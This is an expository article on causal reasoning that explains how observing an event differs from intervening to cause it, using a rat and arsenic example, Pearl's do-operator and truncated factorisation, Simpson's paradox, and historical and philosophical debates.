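# Observing an effect versus intervening to bring it about: how each changes beliefs about causes

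## The rat and the arsenic: seeing a death and causing one

Observing an event and intervening to bring it about are both ways of knowing that it happened, but they support different conclusions about its causes. A variable is anything that can turn out in more than one way, such as whether a patient has a fever. An *observation* is learning a variable's value when nothing has been done to set it. An *intervention* sets the variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. A thermometer that reads 39 degrees under a child's tongue is good evidence of a fever, but the same reading is no evidence to someone who saw the child dip the thermometer in hot tea.

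The distinction matters wherever people use statistics to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a randomised drug trial. Education and health insurance normally influence who takes a drug, but in the trial a coin flip decides who takes it, so researchers can separate the drug's effect from the effects of education and insurance. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the distinction its best-known mathematical form in *Causality* (2000), and much later work builds on it.

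Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, illustrate it with a rat that may eat arsenic today and may die today. They wrote the example for P-log, a language that combines logic programming with probability, but the arithmetic needs no programming. It starts from three numbers:

- the probability that the rat eats arsenic is 0.4;
- if it eats arsenic, the probability that it dies is 0.8;
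- if it does not, the probability that it dies is 0.01.

These probabilities measure how strongly a reasoner believes something. The 0.4 is a *prior*, the probability of a claim before the reasoner learns a piece of information; the probability afterwards is the *posterior*. The other two numbers are conditional probabilities. P(death | arsenic), read "the probability of death given arsenic", is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of arsenic.

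Multiplying along each branch gives four possible worlds, which together cover everything that could happen to the rat.

| Possible world | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eats arsenic, dies | 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Eats arsenic, survives | 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Eats no arsenic, dies | 0.6 × 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Eats no arsenic, survives | 0.6 × 0.99 | 0.594 |

### Finding the rat dead

Suppose someone finds the rat dead and knows nothing else about how it died. This rules out the two worlds in which it survives. *Conditioning* means discarding the possibilities that conflict with the evidence and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. The remaining worlds have probabilities 0.32 and 0.006, which sum to 0.326, so the posterior probability of arsenic is 0.32 / 0.326, or about 0.98. The reasoner, who had thought poison somewhat unlikely, is now nearly sure of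 it. Finding the rat alive would have lowered the probability of arsenic to 0.08 / 0.674, or about 0.12.

Bayes' rule is the same calculation in one line:

P(arsenic | death) = P(death | arsenic) × P(arsenic) / P(death)

The calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds of arsenic are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2/3. Death is 80 times as probable with arsenic as without it (0.8 against 0.01), so the likelihood ratio is 80. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 53 to 1, which is again a probability of about 0.98. The death is strong evidence of arsenic largely because rats in this example rarely die of anything else.

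The accepted manuscript by Baral and colleagues, from December 2008, gives a different answer for this example because of an arithmetic slip. They print 0.01 as the chance of death without arsenic but multiply as if it were 0.1, so they enter 0.06 and 0.54 for the two worlds without arsenic instead of 0.006 and 0.594. The wrong entries still sum to 0.6, so checking that the probabilities of all four worlds add up to one does not reveal the mistake. They therefore report a probability of death of 0.38 and a posterior probability of arsenic of 0.8421. A June 2008 draft by Baral, Gelfond and Rushton has the same figures. They probably meant the printed 0.01, since Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2011), in *P-log*, use it again when they restate the example.

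The error lowers the likelihood ratio from 80 to 8, so it understates how strongly the death suggests arsenic. The death still raises the probability of arsenic with either ratio. The calculation for a rat that someone has killed does not use the ratio.

### Killing the rat

If someone shoots the rat for reasons unrelated to what it ate, the two worlds in which it survives drop out as before, but the weights on the other two are different. When someone merely finds the rat dead, each remaining world's weight is multiplied by the probability of death in that world, 0.8 with arsenic and 0.01 without. Those factors don't apply after the shooting, because the bullet kills the rat whether or not it ate arsenic. Without them, the weights are 0.4 for the world with arsenic and 0.6 for the world without. These already sum to one, so the probability of arsenic is 0.4, the same as before the shot.

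Treating the shot rat as if it had been found dead would give a probability of 0.98 that it had eaten poison. By that reasoning, a person could become almost certain that any rat had eaten poison by shooting it. Bayes' rule is valid here, but the calculation mistakenly uses conditional probabilities for rats that die in the ordinary way, and this rat was shot.

To say which probabilities an intervention leaves alone, one needs a record of what causes what. A *causal graph* is a diagram without loops in which an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. The direct causes of a variable are its *parents*, and everything that it affects, directly or through other variables, is its *descendants*. The rat's graph has a single arrow:

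arsenic → death

Arsenic is the parent and death is its descendant. An intervention on a variable overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves the other causal relations as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable, and gives the example of a gas grill. Pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas level. The new flame changes how well the meat cooks, because the meat is a descendant of the flame, but the setting of the gas knob stays the same. Shooting the rat likewise breaks the arrow from arsenic to death, so the death is not evidence of what the rat ate. Pearl writes such an intervention with a "do-operator", as do(death).

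### Feeding the rat

In the other direction, from cause to effect, seeing the rat eat arsenic and feeding it arsenic give the same chance of death. The rat's prior chance of dying is 0.326. If someone sees it eat arsenic of its own accord, conditioning raises this to 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8. If someone feeds it arsenic, the chance is also 0.8. Arsenic has no parents in the graph, so forcing the rat to eat it removes no arrows, and the arrow from arsenic to death stays in place.

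| | Someone observes it | Someone brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| The rat is dead: probability that it ate arsenic | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| The rat has eaten arsenic: probability that it dies | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models*, from artint.info, defines a causal mechanism so that a conditional probability qualifies only if it is the same whether one observes the parents' values or sets them. The probability that a light is on given that its switch is up normally qualifies. But the probability that the switch is up given that the light is off does not, because seeing that the light is off suggests the switch is down, while unscrewing a lit bulb gives no reason to think so.

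Observing a cause and producing it do not always support the same conclusion about its effect. They do here because nothing else links arsenic to death. Baral and colleagues state in a footnote their assumption that whatever determines whether a poisoning kills, such as the rat's constitution and the strength of the poison, is independent of whatever determines whether the rat is poisoned. Suppose instead that frail rats are more likely to take the bait. A rat seen eating arsenic would then be more likely to be frail, and so more likely to die, than a rat picked at random and fed the same dose. Frailty would be a *common cause*, a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlated.

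A common cause can even reverse the apparent effect. The same paper uses an example from Pearl in which patients, half of them men and half women, choose whether to take an experimental drug. Three quarters of the men take it, but only a quarter of the women do.

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 70% |
| Women | 20% | 30% |
| All patients, as observed | 50% | 40% |

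The drug lowers recovery by ten points in each sex, yet patients who take it recover more often than patients who do not, because most of those who take it are men, and men recover more often anyway. If sex influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, and no other factor influences both, then 40% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug (the average of 60% for men and 20% for women), and 50% would recover if no one did. Learning that a patient of unknown sex has taken the drug should therefore raise our estimate of that patient's chance of recovery, even though giving someone the drug lowers their chance. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It does not arise with the rat, because that graph has no common cause like sex.

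### The same numbers with the arrow reversed

All of this depends on the direction of the arrow between arsenic and death, which cannot be determined from the four probabilities. The table of possible worlds came from starting with arsenic and asking how probable death was in each case. Starting with death gives the same table if death has a probability of 0.326 and arsenic has a probability of about 0.98 if the rat dies and 0.12 if it lives. The products are again 0.32, 0.08, 0.006 and 0.594. These numbers fit the graph death → arsenic exactly as well as they fit arsenic → death, so no count of dead and living rats could favour one graph over the other.

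The two graphs nevertheless imply different results when someone intervenes. If the arrow ran from death to arsenic, shooting the rat would raise the probability of arsenic to 0.98, and feeding it arsenic would leave its chance of dying at 0.326.

A graph with no arrow between arsenic and death can produce the table too. Suppose a pest controller visits on 40% of days. On those days, and only those, the rat eats a bait with too little arsenic to harm it, and a trap kills the rat with probability 0.8. On other days it dies with probability 0.01. The visit is a common cause of the eating and the death, and the four worlds have their usual probabilities. Someone who sees the rat eat the bait should expect it to die with probability 0.8, because the trap is probably out. Someone who feeds it the bait on a day chosen at random should expect it to die with probability 0.326.

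| Causal graph | Probability of arsenic after someone kills the rat | Probability of death after someone feeds it arsenic |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic → death | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Death → arsenic | 0.98 | 0.326 |
| Arsenic ← visit → death | 0.4 | 0.326 |

With rats and arsenic nobody takes the reversed arrow seriously, since everyone knows that poison kills and that dead animals do not eat. But that knowledge comes from outside the table. Where it is missing, the choice can be hard. Poverty may cause sickness and sickness may cause poverty, and a correlation between them fits either story. (A causal graph has no loops, so artint.info handles a case where both are true by giving each variable a date: sickness now leads to poverty later, and poverty now to sickness later.)

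Recording more variables helps only sometimes. In a chain A → B → C, A and C are correlated, but once one knows B, learning A adds nothing about C. The reversed chain implies the same pattern, and so does a fork A ← B → C, in which B is a common cause, so the three cannot be distinguished by observation alone. But when two arrows meet, as in A → B ← C, A and C are independent until one learns B, and then they become correlated. This pattern can settle the direction of some arrows, but it cannot occur with only two variables.

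An experiment can rule out causal graphs that the counts cannot. artint.info defines X as a direct cause of Y if intervening on X, with all other variables held constant, can affect Y. For example, making it rain can create mud, but making mud does not cause rain. To test whether arsenic kills rats, one could feed it to rats picked at random and see whether more of them die. A death rate near 0.8 would rule out both rival graphs in the table.

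Classical probability theory can represent an intervention, but only with a separate set of probabilities for it. Gelfond and Rushton, in *Causal and Probabilistic Reasoning in P-log*, give this as one of their reasons for adopting Pearl's approach. Classical methods would need one probabilistic model to predict what follows from observing that a variable has some value, and another to predict what follows from fixing it at that value. A causal graph, together with the probability of each variable given its parents, gives both predictions from a single model.

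## The do-operator and the proof that beliefs about causes do not change

Shooting the rat left the probability of arsenic at 0.4 because the bullet, not the rat's diet, determined whether it died. More generally, setting any variable from outside in a causal graph without loops leaves the probabilities of its causes unchanged. Proving this requires a more exact account of what an intervention does to a causal model.

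### Replacing an equation

A *structural causal model* describes how each variable gets its value. In *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (first published in 1995), Galles and Pearl (2013) build one from four parts: the observed variables, unobserved disturbances, a probability distribution over those disturbances, and a function for each observed variable that determines its value from other variables and the disturbances. Each of these functions is called a *structural equation*.

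The rat needs two of them. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

- The rat eats arsenic if U₁ is below 0.4.
- The rat dies if U₂ is below 0.8 and it has eaten arsenic, or if U₂ is below 0.01.

U₁ stands for everything that determines whether the rat finds and takes the bait. U₂ stands for the rat's constitution, the strength of the dose and the other dangers the rat faces that day. Together, the two rules give the four possible worlds the same probabilities as before.

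A structural equation runs one way, from causes to effect, and ordinary algebra cannot express this direction. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a 1996 lecture, Pearl (2009) describes a device that doubles its input X to get Y and then adds one to get Z, so that Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. Forcing Y to 0 makes Z equal 1 and leaves X unchanged. Algebra lets us rewrite the equations as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, which have the same solutions. As structural equations, though, these describe a different device, in which forcing Y to 0 makes X equal 0 and leaves Z unchanged.

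The *do-operator*, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and keeps every other equation. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into X. For the shot rat, "the rat dies" replaces the rule about U₂ and the rule about U₁ stays, so the probability of arsenic is still 0.4.

P(arsenic | do(death)) is the probability of arsenic in a second model, which we get by altering the original one. It is not an ordinary conditional probability, because do(death) is not an event in the original model, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the notation misleading for that reason. The original model's probabilities determine how to update on any observation but not how to respond to an action, as Pearl (2013) explains in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper from 1994. A reasoner who simply conditioned on a barometer's reading would expect a storm just as much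 after setting the needle by hand as after observing the same reading.

### One factor fewer

When the graph has no loops and the disturbances are independent of one another, the probability of a whole possible world is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

The term paᵢ is the values of the parents of Xᵢ. If a variable has no parents, its factor is its unconditional probability. For the rat, the product is P(arsenic) × P(death | arsenic), the same multiplication along each branch that produced the table of worlds.

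Under do(Xₖ = xₖ), any world in which Xₖ has some other value gets probability zero. In the remaining worlds, the factor for Xₖ drops out:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xₖ = xₖ)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) for every i except k

This is called the *truncated factorisation*. *Causal graphical models*, a chapter of University of Oxford course notes, adds that the graph must be correct, since an error in the arrows means deleting or keeping the wrong factor.

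Dropping a factor is the same as dividing by it, so the formula is easy to compare with conditioning. If we find the rat dead, we divide the probabilities of both remaining worlds by the overall probability of death, 0.326. If someone shot the rat, we instead divide each world's probability by the probability of death given whether the rat ate arsenic in that world, which gives 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4 with arsenic and 0.006 / 0.01 = 0.6 without. If someone feeds the rat arsenic, both methods divide by 0.4, because arsenic has no parents and its factor is simply P(arsenic).

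The truncated product also works where the division fails. If rats never died without arsenic, the world in which an unpoisoned rat dies would have a probability of zero, and conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero. The truncated product still gives that world a probability of 0.6 once someone shoots the rat, because an intervention can produce combinations of events that never occur on their own.

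### The proof

Let X be any variable in a causal graph without loops, let D be the descendants of X, and let N be all the other variables. The claim is that intervening on X does not change the joint distribution of N, that is, P(N | do(X = x)) = P(N).

1. No variable in N has X or a member of D as a parent, since it would then be a descendant of X itself. The factors for N therefore contain only the values of variables in N.
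2. By the truncated factorisation, P(N, D | do(X = x)) is the product of the factors for N and the factors for D, with x filled in wherever X appears as a parent.
3. To get the probability of N alone, add up over all the values of D. Because the graph has no loops, some member of D is not a parent of anything. Its value appears only in its own factor, and the probabilities in that factor sum to one. The factor disappears. Repeating the step removes the rest of D, and only the factors for N remain.
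4. Now start from the original distribution and remove D in the same way. The factor P(x | parents of X) is still there, but nothing that remains has X as a parent. Adding up over all the values of X turns this factor into one too. Again only the factors for N remain, so the two distributions of N are equal.

Observation gives a different answer because it keeps the factor that the intervention deletes. Someone who sees that X = x cannot sum P(x | parents of X) to one, because X now has a single value. Removing D and rescaling leaves

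P(N | X = x) = P(N) × P(x | parents of X) / P(x)

The fraction is the probability of x given these parents divided by its overall probability. For the rat found dead, it is 0.8 / 0.326, or about 2.45, in the world with arsenic, and about 0.03 in the world without. Multiplying the priors of 0.4 and 0.6 by these numbers gives posteriors of 0.98 and 0.02. Without the factor P(x | parents of X), the value of X cannot affect the probability of N.

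N contains all the causes of X, direct and remote, because a cause that was also a descendant of X would create a loop. N also contains variables that do not cause X. For example, low air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings. If X is the reading, the storm is in N, and setting the needle by hand does not change the probability of the storm or the low pressure. The result can fail when there are loops. If higher wages raise prices and higher prices raise wages, forcing prices up will raise wages, even though wages are a cause of prices.

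Structural equations allow a shorter argument with a stronger conclusion. In any particular case, the equations for N determine its values from the values of the disturbances, without using X. Replacing the equation for X therefore leaves everything in N unchanged. For example, shooting a rat this evening does not change what it has already eaten. The argument does not require the disturbances to be independent, so it also covers models in which a hidden common cause links X to other variables.

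Sargsyan (2026), in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models*, considers an extreme case of a common cause, in which X and Y both exactly copy a variable U that equals 1 with probability p. Observing X = 1 makes it certain that Y = 1, but forcing X to either 1 or 0 leaves the probability that Y = 1 at p. Sargsyan proved this difference in Cubical Agda, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Sargsyan also notes that "X = 1" describes the same set of outcomes whether someone observes it or brings it about. A description of the outcome alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and the difference has to come from the mechanisms that produce the outcome.

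### The sprinkler

Galles and Pearl illustrate the operator with a pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The full product is

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Turning the sprinkler on deletes P(sprinkler | season) and sets the sprinkler to "on" in the factor for wetness. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it has probably not rained, but someone who has just turned it on can infer neither. Both people can expect the pavement to be wet.

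Galles and Pearl give no numbers, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate the pattern. Suppose there are two equally likely seasons. The sprinkler is on 80% of the time in the dry season and 20% of the time in the wet one. It rains on 10% of days in the dry season and 60% in the wet one, and the pavement is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on.

| | Dry season | Rain | Wet pavement |
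|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Someone sees the sprinkler on | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Someone turns it on | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Someone sees the sprinkler off | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Someone turns it off | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both interventions leave the probabilities of the season and the rain at their priors. The last column also shows that confusing observation with intervention can lead to wrong predictions about effects. Finding the sprinkler off suggests the wet season, and so a good chance of rain. Turning it off doesn't change the probability of rain, so the pavement is less likely to be wet than if the sprinkler had been found off.

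Pearl's lecture describes a cruder version of the mistake, one that early artificial intelligence programs were prone to. Suppose a programmer gives a computer the rules that if the grass is wet, it rained, and that if we break a bottle, the grass will get wet. The computer infers that if we break the bottle, it rained.

### The drug that helps only in the totals

In the drug example of Simpson's paradox, sex influences whether a person takes the drug, just as the season influences whether the sprinkler is on. The joint probability is the product P(sex) × P(drug | sex) × P(recovery | sex, drug).

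Since 75% of men but 25% of women take the drug, learning that a patient has taken it raises the probability that the patient is male from 0.5 to 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. Giving someone the drug deletes the factor P(drug | sex) from the joint distribution, so the probability that the patient is male stays at 0.5. The recovery rates for each sex are the same in both cases, and only the mixture of men and women differs.

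| | Patient is male | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug by choice | 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Goes without by choice | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Has to take the drug | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Has to go without | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 |

The invariance result rules out such a reversal between the two interventions. Sex is not a descendant of the drug, so the weights given to men and women are the same whether we force patients to take the drug or to go without it. If the drug lowers recovery in each sex, it must also lower the average. A reversal can occur under observation because the weights differ between patients who took the drug and those who did not.

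Baral and colleagues reach the correct figures of 0.4 and 0.5 for the two interventions despite another error. For patients who go without the drug, they multiply by the probability of taking it, using 0.75 instead of 0.25 for men and 0.25 instead of 0.75 for women. As with the rat, the probabilities of the worlds still sum to one. Using those worlds to calculate recovery among patients who chose to go without the drug would give 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the paradox would disappear. The error does not affect the figures for the interventions because do(drug) deletes the factor that contains it.

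Baral and colleagues also note that a different assumption about the direction of causality may lead to a different conclusion. Suppose the same table divided patients by their blood pressure a week after treatment, with "low" in place of "male" and "high" in place of "female". Suppose also that the drug lowers blood pressure and that nothing affecting recovery influences who takes it. Blood pressure is now an effect of the drug, so forcing someone to take it raises the probability of low pressure to 0.75. The probability of recovery is then 0.5 with the drug and 0.4 without it, whether the treatment is observed or forced. A doctor should therefore recommend the drug, which is the opposite of the advice when the table divided patients by sex.

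### Exchanging and deleting actions

Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain the do-operator, with the aim of turning them into probabilities that researchers can estimate by observation alone. One rule is about ignoring irrelevant observations. The rules about actions have these simplest forms:

- *Exchange*: P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x) if no path connects X and Y after we remove the arrows out of X.
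- *Deletion*: P(y | do(x)) = P(y) if no path connects X and Y after we remove the arrows into X.

A path does not count as a connection here if two arrows on it point to the same variable. The longer forms of the rules cover additional observations and actions, and require more conditions.

The exchange rule applies to feeding the rat arsenic. Removing the arrow out of arsenic leaves nothing connecting arsenic and death, so seeing the rat eat arsenic and feeding it arsenic give the same chance of death. The deletion rule applies to shooting the rat. Removing the arrow into death also disconnects them, so P(arsenic | do(death)) = P(arsenic). The exchange rule does not apply to the shooting, because death has no outgoing arrows to remove and the arrow from arsenic still connects them. In general, exchange requires that X and Y have no common cause and that Y not be a cause of X, while deletion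 requires only that Y not be a descendant of X.

Together the rules can predict the effect of an action when some of the relevant causes are out of sight. Suppose nobody has recorded the season. To find the probability of a wet pavement after someone turns the sprinkler off, Galles and Pearl's method is to consider rain and no rain separately:

P(wet | do(off)) = P(wet | do(off), rain) × P(rain | do(off)) + P(wet | do(off), no rain) × P(no rain | do(off))

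Deletion replaces P(rain | do(off)) with P(rain), since the sprinkler does not affect the weather. Exchange replaces P(wet | do(off), rain) with P(wet | off, rain), since with the sprinkler off, once we know whether it rained, knowing the season does not help us predict whether the pavement is wet. With the invented numbers, this gives 1 × 0.35 + 0 × 0.65 = 0.35, as in the table, without any data on the seasons.

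Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, applies the rules to an old dispute about smoking. Defenders of tobacco had suggested that an unknown gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. In Pearl's graph, smoking causes tar deposits in the lungs and tar causes cancer, while the gene may affect smoking and cancer but does not affect tar directly. Tar is an effect of smoking, so by the deletion rule P(smoking | do(tar)) = P(smoking): putting tar into people's lungs would not change how many of them had smoked. This makes it possible to calculate the effect of tar on cancer by averaging over smokers and non-smokers in their usual proportions. Combining that with the effect of smoking on tar gives

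P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(tar | smoking) × Σ P(cancer | tar, s) × P(s)

where the first sum runs over the possible levels of tar and the second over smoking habits s. Every term on the right is an ordinary observed probability, and none mentions the gene. The answer is only as good as the graph, however. It would be wrong if smoking also caused cancer by some route other than tar.

### Does an intervention leave everything else alone?

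The truncated factorisation assumes that an intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others as they were. Philosophers call this assumption *modularity*, and early economists called it *autonomy*. Pearl illustrates it with a circuit diagram. An engineer can use the diagram to predict what the circuit will do if someone holds a wire at zero or swaps one kind of gate for another, even if the designer never considered such changes, because altering one gate does not alter the rest.

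The proof assumes modularity when it keeps the factors for N unchanged from the original distribution. That assumption fails if someone kills the rat by flooding the barn early in the morning and the water washes away the bait. The rat's death is still no evidence about its diet, but the probability that it eats arsenic today falls below 0.4 because the flood removed the bait.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 2007 that real policies are often like the flood. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, quotes her objection that a policy "may affect a host of changes in other variables in the system", including unforeseen ones. On his account, she therefore considered causal models nearly useless for evaluating policies, and used the term "impostor counterfactuals" for the results analysts get when they substitute a clean do(x) for the messier action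 a government would actually take. The economist Robert Lucas had made a related complaint in 1976, when he blamed the failed predictions of the large economic models of the 1960s on equations that changed when policy did.

Pearl replies that such cases address the wrong question and do not undermine the method. If a policy I raises X and has side effects, the analyst should calculate P(y | do(I)), including every side effect, rather than P(y | do(x)). The method allows this because do can replace several equations at once. For the flooded barn, the right intervention sets "death" to true and "arsenic" to false, and no one would then expect the rat's diet to stay at its prior probability.

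This reply preserves the theorem, which is about setting X and nothing else. It helps less with unforeseen side effects, because an analyst can include in do(I) only the changes they know about. Cartwright's practical worry remains to that extent. The mathematics cannot determine whether a given way of killing a rat leaves its diet unchanged, because that depends on facts about barns and floods.

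Cartwright has also criticised the product formula itself. It depends on the *Markov condition*, which says that once we know a variable's parents, its other non-descendants give no further information about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that she denies this must hold where causes work by genuine chance, and that Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have tried to defend it in such cases. Suppose a cause produces either both of two effects or neither, at random. Even when we know that the cause is present, we can infer with certainty from one effect whether the other occurred, so giving each effect its own factor yields the wrong probabilities. It is also unclear whether anyone could intervene on one of the effects without disturbing the process that produces the other. The shorter proof from structural equations does not need the product formula, but it assumes that the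 disturbances settle every outcome, and where causes work by genuine chance, there may be nothing that does so.

### From Haavelmo to Pearl

Economists had the idea of changing one equation and keeping the rest long before there was a symbol for it. In 1943 Trygve Haavelmo asked what would happen to consumption if a government used taxes and spending to hold national income at a chosen level. According to Pearl, Haavelmo kept the equations for consumption and private investment and changed only the one for income, adding a term for government spending that would adjust to keep income constant. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified the procedure by "wiping out" the equation for the controlled variable.

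Haavelmo had also asked what the number a means in an equation such as y = ax + error, when a second equation makes x depend on y. It is the amount by which y would change, per unit of x, if someone set x from outside, not the slope a statistician would find by plotting observed values of y against x. Pearl says the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth were still arguing over this in 1992. Goldberger took ax to be the expected value of y if x were fixed, and Wermuth objected that it did not match the expected value of y given x. Both cited Haavelmo. In Pearl's view both were right, because the number describes an intervention and no fact about the observed distribution corresponds to it.

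The truncated factorisation has several independent origins. Pearl's 1995 paper notes that it follows from James Robins's 1986 formula and from the manipulation theorem in the 1993 book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Spirtes and his colleagues report that Stephen Fienberg had already conjectured the factorisation in a seminar in 1991. Their theorem is more general, since it allows an intervention to change several conditional probabilities at once and to leave some of the arrows into a variable in place. Their book and a 1993 paper by Pearl also represented the wiping out of equations as the deletion of arrows.

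The notation took longer to settle. Moisés Goldszmidt and Pearl wrote do(X = x) in 1992, and Pearl changed it to set(X = x) in 1993. He returned to "do" in the 1994 paper that introduced the three rules, then used "set" again in 1995. His 1993 paper also gave a second way to calculate the same results. It keeps the original arrows, adds the intervention to the graph as another parent of X, and conditions on that new variable in the ordinary way.

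## Intervening as conditioning on how the effect came about

Pearl's 1993 method adds the intervention to the graph as one more variable, which suggests that intervening may need no rule of its own. Someone who shoots a rat knows more about its death than someone who finds it dead. If each conditions on everything they know, ordinary probability theory may give both the right answer.

### Adding the shot to the graph

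To try this on the rat, let a third variable record whether someone shoots it:

arsenic → death ← shot

Suppose someone shoots the rat with probability 0.05, whatever it has eaten, and the shot always kills. A rat that is not shot dies with the usual probability, 0.8 with arsenic and 0.01 without. The overall probability of death is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.81 for a rat that has eaten arsenic and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 for one that has not.

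| What the reasoner knows | Calculation | Probability of arsenic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.4 |
| The rat is dead | 0.4 × 0.81 / (0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.0595) | 0.90 |
| The rat is dead and nobody shot it | 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.01) | 0.98 |
| The rat is dead and someone shot it | 0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) | 0.4 |

Every posterior in the table comes from conditioning. A death of unknown origin now raises the probability of arsenic to 0.90 rather than 0.98, because there is a 14% chance that someone shot the rat. Once the reasoner learns of the shot, the probability returns to exactly 0.4, the same answer as the do-operator gives. Any prior probability of a shot above zero, not just 0.05, would give this answer.

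Statisticians call this pattern *explaining away*: once we know that an effect has occurred, learning that one of its causes was present usually makes the others less probable. The explanation is often only partial. If the bullet killed nine times in ten and surviving rats still faced their usual dangers, the probability of death would be 0.98 with arsenic and 0.901 without. A rat that died after being shot would then have eaten arsenic with probability 0.42, slightly above the prior, because poison would still account for a few of the deaths. A hard intervention is the limiting case, equivalent to a bullet that always kills. Death is then equally probable with and without arsenic, so it is no evidence about whether the rat ate any.

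### Intervention variables and regimes

The same construction works for any variable X. An *intervention variable* F is an extra parent of X that records whether someone has set X and to what value. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, describe Pearl's version, in which F is either "idle" or "set(x)" for some value x. When F is idle, X depends on its other parents in the usual way. When F is set(x), X takes the value x whatever its other parents are. Conditioning on F = set(x) therefore turns the factor for X into one, which leaves the truncated factorisation:

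P(y | F = set(x)) = P(y | do(X = x))

The 1993 book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines similarly uses one graph for both the ordinary population and the manipulated one, with an added variable that shows which population a case belongs to.

The equation holds only if F is independent of the causes of X and affects other variables only through X. We need some causal knowledge to judge whether a real action meets those conditions. Heckerman and Shachter's example is a study of whether thinking oneself wealthy makes a person happy. Suppose we give someone a large sum of stolen money and tell them it is stolen. For a person who doesn't care where money comes from, this is an intervention on wealth. For most people it isn't, because knowing the money is stolen affects their happiness directly.

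For this reason Heckerman and Shachter started from decisions rather than interventions. They used *influence diagrams*, which decision analysts had drawn for two decades. These graphs distinguish decision variables, whose values a person chooses, from chance variables, whose values the person can affect at most indirectly. A chance variable is "unresponsive" to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it would have the same value whatever the person chose. For example, what the rat has already eaten is unresponsive to the decision to shoot it.

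Unresponsiveness is stronger than independence. If someone bets on a fair coin, the probability of winning is 1/2 whether they choose heads or tails, so winning is independent of the bet. But for any given toss, changing the bet would change whether they win, so winning is responsive to the bet. An ordinary influence diagram that leaves out the coin may therefore have no arrow from the bet to the win, although the bet is a cause of winning. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013; first published in 1994) adds that a person can in principle observe an unresponsive variable before deciding. Before choosing whether to fire, the shooter could have watched the rat eat but could not have seen the result of the shot.

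The statistician Philip Dawid also starts from decisions. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he calls F a *regime indicator*. For a medical treatment, it has three values: the patient receives the treatment, the patient receives the control, or, in the observational regime, something other than the analyst's choice determines which the patient receives. Unlike the shot, which has probability 0.05, a regime indicator has no probability, because the decision-maker will choose the regime. Dawid extends the rules of conditional independence to cover such variables, so we can still ask whether a distribution changes between regimes.

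The rat example needs two independence statements. If F records whether someone kills the rat, then whether the rat has eaten arsenic is independent of F, and its probability is 0.4 in every regime. If F records whether someone feeds the rat arsenic, then death is independent of F once we know whether the rat has eaten arsenic. A poisoned rat dies with probability 0.8 however it came to eat the poison.

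If the arrow ran from death to arsenic and F recorded whether someone kills the rat, arsenic would instead be independent of F given death. Adding F thus lets us distinguish two graphs that we could not tell apart from data on arsenic and death alone, however many rats we counted. The arrows from arsenic and F meet at death in only one of them.

### One rule and two pieces of evidence

On this view, people who observe and people who intervene follow the same rule but get different answers because they have different evidence. Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used this idea to reinterpret a dispute among philosophers about rational choice, arguing that much of it depends on whether a person conditions on an event E or on a separate event I, an action that brings E about. According to Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, Meek and Glymour held that the two camps share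 their normative principles and disagree about "the causal processes at work" when someone decides.

A person who finds the rat dead conditions on E, its death, while a person who shoots it conditions on I, the shot, and therefore also on E. If the shooter conditioned only on E, they would be leaving out evidence, and correcting that mistake would not require a special rule of belief change.

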